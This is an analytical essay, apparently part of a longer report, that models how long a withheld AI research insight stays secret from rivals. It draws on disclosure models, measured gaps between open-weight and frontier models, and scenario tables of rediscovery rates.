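Commey's example of a nearly empty window has a deployment rate of 0.5 a year, an adversary rate of 4 a year and a window of one year. The defence comes first only 11% of the time. Extending the window hardly helps, because the chance stays at about 11% even with unlimited time. Adversaries need three months on average and defenders two years, so the solution is to build the defence faster. If the deployment rate were also 4 a year, the defenders' chance would rise to 50%.

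A short delay can still be enough if the defence is nearly ready. Against the same fast adversaries, a defence certain to be ready in six weeks has a 63% chance of being ready before they make the discovery. At the running example's total rate of 1 a year, the chance is 89%. A discoverer who hears that rivals will soon have the discovery should ask how much work remains on the defence before concluding that secrecy is pointless.

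The formula leaves out the risk that the selected defenders will leak what they are told. Suppose the adversary rate is 1 a year, the deployment rate is 2.5 a year and the window is one year. The defence then comes first 69% of the time. If the discoverer tells 20 organisations and each leaks at a rate of 0.05 a year, the adversary rate doubles to 2 and the chance falls to 55%. The organisations would have to raise the deployment rate to about 4.5 to make up for the leaks. Each of them might also decide to publish, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

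Commey also compares four complete policies: controlled access, a defenders-first window followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. At the illustrative values, the best choice is a defenders-first window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the model limits the window to two years and the result is close to that limit.

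Across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 44% of cases, the window in 31% and controlled access in 18%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend on how widely the inputs vary. Controlled access was best in only 8% of cases with narrow input ranges, but in 32% with wide ones. The benefits of openness and the risks of relying on a single provider affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly adversaries found substitutes.

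Nobody has measured the rate at which either group obtains a substitute. Commey cites measured lags between closed and open AI models, but notes that these differ from how long a particular group takes to get one. The model also excludes common shocks, such as a competitor's release that reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. Such a release could end the delay for both groups at once, and any disadvantage to defenders would then be much smaller than the two groups' separate rates suggest.

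The results also apply less well to ideas than to trained models. A laboratory can let people use a model on its own computers without giving them a copy, and it can monitor them or cut off their access. But a defender usually has to know a method to use it, and the discoverer cannot take that knowledge back. Ideas therefore have no close equivalent to controlled access in Commey's sense, and leaks from people who have been told the idea matter more.

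### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers face the same problem when they decide how long to give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. In Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a planner acting in the public interest sets this protected period, and its length affects both the speed and the quality of the maker's patch. The planner can therefore use the threat of disclosure to influence the maker, whereas in Commey's model the deployment rate does not depend on the length of the window.

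Suppose a maker would take six months to patch a flaw without a deadline, but 60 days with a 90-day deadline. If other people find the flaw at a rate of 0.45 a year, close to the browser rates, the chance that someone finds it before the patch is 20% without the deadline and 7% with it. But some patches will miss the deadline, and attackers can then read about a flaw that nobody has fixed. If this happens one time in ten, the chance that others learn of the flaw before the patch rises to 16%. If more than about 14% of patches miss the deadline, that chance is higher than it would be with no deadline.

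A finished patch does not end the danger either. *Network Security* considers a firm that must decide whether to disclose flaws and issue updates. An update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers identify the flaw. Secrecy protects the customers who never install updates, but only until someone else finds the flaw.

Assume that 20% of customers never install updates, that the rest do so immediately, and that anyone who rediscovers the flaw attacks every unprotected customer from then on. Disclosure exposes 20% of customers at once. If the firm says nothing and issues no patch, nobody is exposed at first, but a rediscovery would expose everyone. With a rediscovery rate of 0.45 a year, the expected share exposed under secrecy reaches 20% after six months. Average exposure over the first year is almost the same under either policy, and after that disclosure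 is clearly better.

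## What the models say about withholding an AI insight

An AI insight is a method or finding about building AI systems that people can pass on in words or code. Commey's model deals with trained AI models, which a thief can run almost at once. A rival that obtains an insight must still train a model with it. There seems to be no public record of how long such insights stay secret. The closest evidence is how far some developers' models lag behind others'.

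### What the measured lags cover

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used an index of scores on many tests to compare the best models overall with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leading model in just 5% of resampled sets of scores. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the lag six months.

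*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

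The measured lag also depends on who tests the model. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on the short tasks, while CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found it about eight months behind on a broader set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

Tests with a maximum score can make a rival look closer than it is. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that on any such test, developers with a fixed budget eventually catch up with developers whose budgets grow exponentially, because better hardware and algorithms raise both groups' scores towards the maximum. The leader can stay ahead forever on a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete. Similar scores on a nearly solved test are therefore weak evidence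 that a rival has the leader's insight.

These figures compare whole models, each of which combines many insights. The best-known case involving mainly one insight is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that R1 performed on a par with o1.

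### Why a lag differs from a wait

A lag runs from one release to another, but the wait for rediscovery runs from one discovery to another. Let T be the wait, P the time the leader takes to release a model after making the discovery, and B the time the rival takes to do the same. The measured lag is then T + B − P, so

T = lag + P − B.

For example, suppose the lag is four months, the leader had the insight for nine months before releasing its model, and the rival needed three months to turn its own discovery into a model. The wait was then ten months. If the leader had released its model after one month and the lag were the same, the wait would have been two months.

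Neither figure would measure how long the insight would have stayed secret if the leader had hidden it completely. Once a model is public, rivals know that its method works and can study the model's behavior. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with little computing power to catch up: innovating, replicating the leader's innovations, or training on the output of the leader's models. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI compares them to runners who broke the four-minute mile once someone had shown it was possible.

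Training on a leader's output also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to other models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Claude. These routes make measured lags shorter than the time others would need to discover a fully hidden idea themselves.

Other features of the data make the lags longer. A rival that has found the method must still train and test a model, and a single training run might take three months. The open-weight figures also exclude rivals that keep their models closed. If another closed laboratory had made the o1 discovery the next day, the open-weight lag would have been the same. Nobody has measured these effects, so the true wait for a hidden insight could be longer or shorter than the four months Epoch AI found.

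### How much one case can establish

Even if the 130 days between o1 and R1 were a clean measurement of a wait, a single wait would give only a very imprecise estimate of the mean. If waits are exponential with a mean of m days, the chance of waiting at least 130 days is exp(−130/m). A wait this long would happen only 2.5% of the time if the mean were about 35 days, and a wait this short would happen only 2.5% of the time if the mean were 14 years. The 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore runs from 35 days to 14 years.

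Two more cases narrow the interval. Open-weight models took about 16 months to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* credits Llama-3-405B with matching it. Epoch AI also describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Dividing the three successes by the total of 2.3 years, as with the secret inventions, gives a rate of 1.3 a year. The interval for the mean wait runs from about four months to 3.7 years. But in all three cases the first developer had shown that the method worked, and people tend to write about replications that succeed, so the estimated rate is too high for insights in general and much too high for hidden ones.

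### Computing power and know-how

Withholding an insight matters less if rivals mainly lack computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, release period and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance.

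Know-how made a large difference among less capable models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Progress shared across the whole field reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Both effects are small compared with the roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute for the best models.

The 61-fold advantage doesn't prove that some developers keep valuable secrets for years. The same study found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between stronger and weaker models after adjusting for their developer and release period. Models from one company can presumably draw on the same secrets, so most of that difference must come from something else, such as specialisation or the data used for a particular model. Developers' advantages also include good engineering, which a rival can't acquire by learning one idea. The study counts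 only training compute, so it provides little evidence about methods like o1's, which also use more compute to answer each question.

The results suggest an upper limit on how long withholding some insights can delay rivals. If an insight makes training three times as efficient, a rival without it can reach the same capability by using three times the compute. If rivals' compute doubles every six months, it triples in 9.5 months. Withholding the insight therefore delays any given capability by at most that long, even if nobody rediscovers it.

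This cap works like a planned publication date. If rivals rediscover the insight at a rate of 3 a year, the mean wait for a rediscovery is 4 months and the mean delay is 3.6 months. At 0.1 a year, the mean wait is 10 years but the mean delay is 9.1 months. A discoverer could therefore keep an efficiency trick secret for a decade and hold rivals back by less than a year. The cap does not apply to insights that enable something more compute alone would not.

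Rivals with little compute can still find important methods. Mok notes that DeepSeek acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

### Own research and diffusion

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. If the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap in capability is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the follower's total speed is

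a + δG.

The follower learns less from the leader as the gap between them narrows, so if the leader stops advancing, the follower takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months to catch up, which is longer than its original lag of G/(a + δG) months.

In Gan's main calibration, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this share by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a simpler version with constant research speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind.

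The formula also implies that, without help from the leader, the follower would need a time of G/a to cover the same gap, which is the lag divided by the share of progress that comes from the follower's own research. For lags of four, six and eight months, this time is about 67, 29 and 19 months respectively. If Gan's targets are roughly right, a lag of a few months is compatible with several years of independent work. A laboratory that withheld one insight would gain much less, because rivals would still learn from its other papers, products and departing staff.

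Recent restrictions on Chinese developers may provide a test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that their lag could grow from three to six months now to nine months if American companies stop them from training on American models' output. If these lags are treated as mean waits, copying would have supplied a third of the total rate if the lag grew from six months to nine, or two thirds if it grew from three. Both shares are below Gan's 81%, though Gan's diffusion includes more than copying. The nine months is a forecast, and the developers are also losing access to rented chips, so even if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the loss of copying.

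### How to estimate the rate

A discoverer can estimate in five steps how long its insight will stay secret. The first is to count the rivals with enough compute to test the idea and staff who would recognise the result. Suppose there are five large laboratories and four small ones, and all of them have seen the discoverer's product and know the method works.

The second step is to set a rate for a typical large laboratory. Past waits can help, but they usually need correcting for the biases above. One can also ask well-informed people how likely one particular laboratory is to make the discovery within a year by its own search. An answer of 10% implies a rate of −ln(0.9), or about 0.1 a year, so the five large laboratories together have a rate of about 0.5 a year.

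Next, the discoverer adjusts the rate for rivals with different resources. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If each small laboratory has a sixteenth of a large one's resources and the effort elasticity is 0.5, its rate is a quarter of the large one's, or 0.025. The four small laboratories together add 0.1, which brings the total to 0.6 a year. Gan also uses an elasticity of 0.5, but as an assumption. The choice of elasticity hardly matters in this example, since the total would be 0.7 with an elasticity of 0.25 and 0.53 with an elasticity of 1.

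The fourth step accounts for uncertainty about how hard the discovery is. Using the same gamma distribution as in the earlier example (shape 2) raises the median wait for independent rediscovery from 13.9 to 16.6 months and the chance that nobody rediscovers the insight within five years from 5% to 16%.

Finally, the discoverer adds the rates for the other routes. With the same staff turnover as in the earlier example, 20 people who know the method add 0.1 a year. If copying from the product adds another 0.3, the total is 1 a year and the median wait is 8.3 months. Allowing for unknown difficulty now raises the median by only two weeks, because the other routes limit how long even a very hard discovery stays secret.

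This is the wait until a rival has the insight, from which the discoverer must still work out the delay.

### Three scenarios

The example above, a method behind a visible capability, is the middle scenario. The other two are a small training improvement that many laboratories are looking for and an unusual idea that few people take seriously. All the rates are annual and are assumptions.

| Assumed scenario | Own search | Copying | Theft, leaks and staff | Total |
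|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training refinement many seek | 2.5 (10 groups at 0.25) | 0 | 0.5 (100 people know) | 3 |
| Method behind a visible capability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 (20 people know) | 1 |
| Idea few pursue | 0.08 (2 groups at 0.04) | 0 | 0.02 (4 people know) | 0.1 |

The mean wait for the refinement is four months, the same as Epoch AI's average lag. The rate for the visible capability is close to the 1.3 a year from the three replications. No comparable data support the rate for the idea that few people pursue, and secrecy might last longest for that idea.

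| Assumed scenario | Median wait | One chance in ten of ending within | One chance in ten of lasting beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training refinement many seek | 2.8 months | 13 days | 9 months |
| Method behind a visible capability | 8.3 months | 5 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Idea few pursue, constant rate | 6.9 years | 1.1 years | 23 years |
| Idea few pursue, rate doubles yearly | 2.5 years | 9.5 months | 4.1 years |

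The last row uses the earlier formula for a growing rate. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the new median.

| Assumed change | Refinement | Visible capability | Idea few pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| Rivals search half as fast | 4.8 months | 11.9 months | 11.6 years |
| No theft, leaks or departing staff | 3.3 months | 9.2 months | 8.7 years |
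| Difficulty unknown | 3.1 months | 8.8 months | 7.7 years |
| Total rate doubles every year | 2.6 months | 6.8 months | 2.5 years |
| Ten more large rivals join | 1.5 months | 4.2 months | 1.4 years |

For the refinement, the rivals' search rate matters most, since few new groups are likely to join a search that is already crowded. But no change in the table moves the median by more than two months, and the date of the rivals' next training run can matter more. Suppose the rivals all start large runs on the same day every six months and can use the refinement only at the start of a run. If the next run is six months away, there is a 78% chance that someone rediscovers the refinement in time and withholding causes no delay. The mean delay is 1.7 months. If the next run is about to start, withholding keeps every rival from using the refinement in that run, and the mean delay is 7.7 months.

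For the visible capability, the most important input is how rivals react to seeing it. Ten new groups joining the search would halve the median. If seeing the product had tripled the existing rivals' rates, then keeping it private would have left their own search at a rate of 0.2 and made copying impossible. With leaks still at 0.1, the median would have been 2.3 years instead of 8.3 months. A laboratory that launches the product has therefore already given up most of the delay it could have had.

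The median estimate for the idea few pursue depends on whether the idea stays unpopular. It falls from 6.9 years to 1.4 if ten more groups take up the idea, and to 2.5 if the rate of discovery doubles every year because experiments get cheaper or interest grows. The discoverer should watch for papers and hiring that suggest others are becoming interested, and revise the estimate when they appear. An overlooked group with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year would also halve this median, though it would shorten the median for the refinement by only a few days.

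### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research could raise the rate in all three scenarios, because a laboratory can run many copies at once. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow in the next few years. It also said that the leading laboratories have the most compute to run such systems and can keep their best models to themselves. If so, their rivals' rates will rise by less than their own. A laboratory that leads in automated research might then make discoveries much faster while its secrets last nearly as long as before.

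Ideas that few people pursue are probably the most exposed to rediscovery by AI, since much of their protection comes from a shortage of researchers willing to try them. But copies of one model tend to try the same approaches, and models from different laboratories miss many of the same things, as the tests on software flaws showed.

Suppose that automated research makes rivals ten times as fast at finding ideas of a kind their models tend to suggest, but no faster at finding others. If the discoverer doesn't know which kind its idea is and thinks both equally likely, the chance that the idea stays secret for t years is

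½exp(−t) + ½exp(−0.1t).

The median time the idea stays secret falls from 6.9 years to 1.8, but it still has a 31% chance of staying secret for five years. If the tenfold increase were certain to apply, the median would be 8.3 months and the five-year chance would be under 1%. Counting the automated researchers as independent people would therefore make the discoverer greatly underestimate the chance of long-term secrecy.

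A discoverer that used an AI model to find the insight can test how easy the discovery was by rerunning the search from the same starting point. Suppose 2 of 100 repeat runs succeed and rivals carry out 50 similar searches a year. The implied rate of rediscovery is 0.02 × 50, or 1 a year. With so few successes, the true chance per run could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the rate could be from about 0.1 to 3.5 a year.

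A test like this can easily mislead, because the discoverer already knows the right question to ask and rivals may never ask it. Rivals' models may also be weaker today but better in six months, so the laboratory would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models. It would also need to run the test on its own computers, because sending the question to another company's model could give the secret away. Even so, the test is a more direct measurement than any available for discoveries made by people.

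### Records that would improve the estimates

Laboratories could estimate the rate far more precisely from their own files than from the three replications. Each would list the methods it had kept secret and the date it found each one, then check every year whether anyone else had published them. Methods that nobody had published would count as censored observations. Suppose a laboratory kept 40 methods secret, others published 24 of them, and the average time until publication or the end of the data was 18 months. Dividing the 24 publications by the total of 60 years of secrecy gives a publication rate of 0.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.60.

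The list should include every method the laboratory decided to withhold, and it should be made before anyone knows which ones rivals will find. It should also record how many people knew each method, whether any of them left for a competitor, and when a product first used it. With enough cases, a regression could separate independent rediscovery from leaks and copying, and estimate how much a visible product raises the rate. The dates of discovery and release would give P and B, which could be used to correct the published lags.

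One laboratory's files would still not show whether rivals had made the same discovery and kept quiet. An auditor with access to several laboratories could compare their lists in confidence and count the methods that more than one of them holds. The comparison would have to be secure, since a list of every laboratory's most valuable secrets would be a target for theft. The comparison could also end the secrecy it was meant to measure if a laboratory learned from the auditor that a rival had succeeded where it had failed. The auditor should therefore publish only totals, after a delay.
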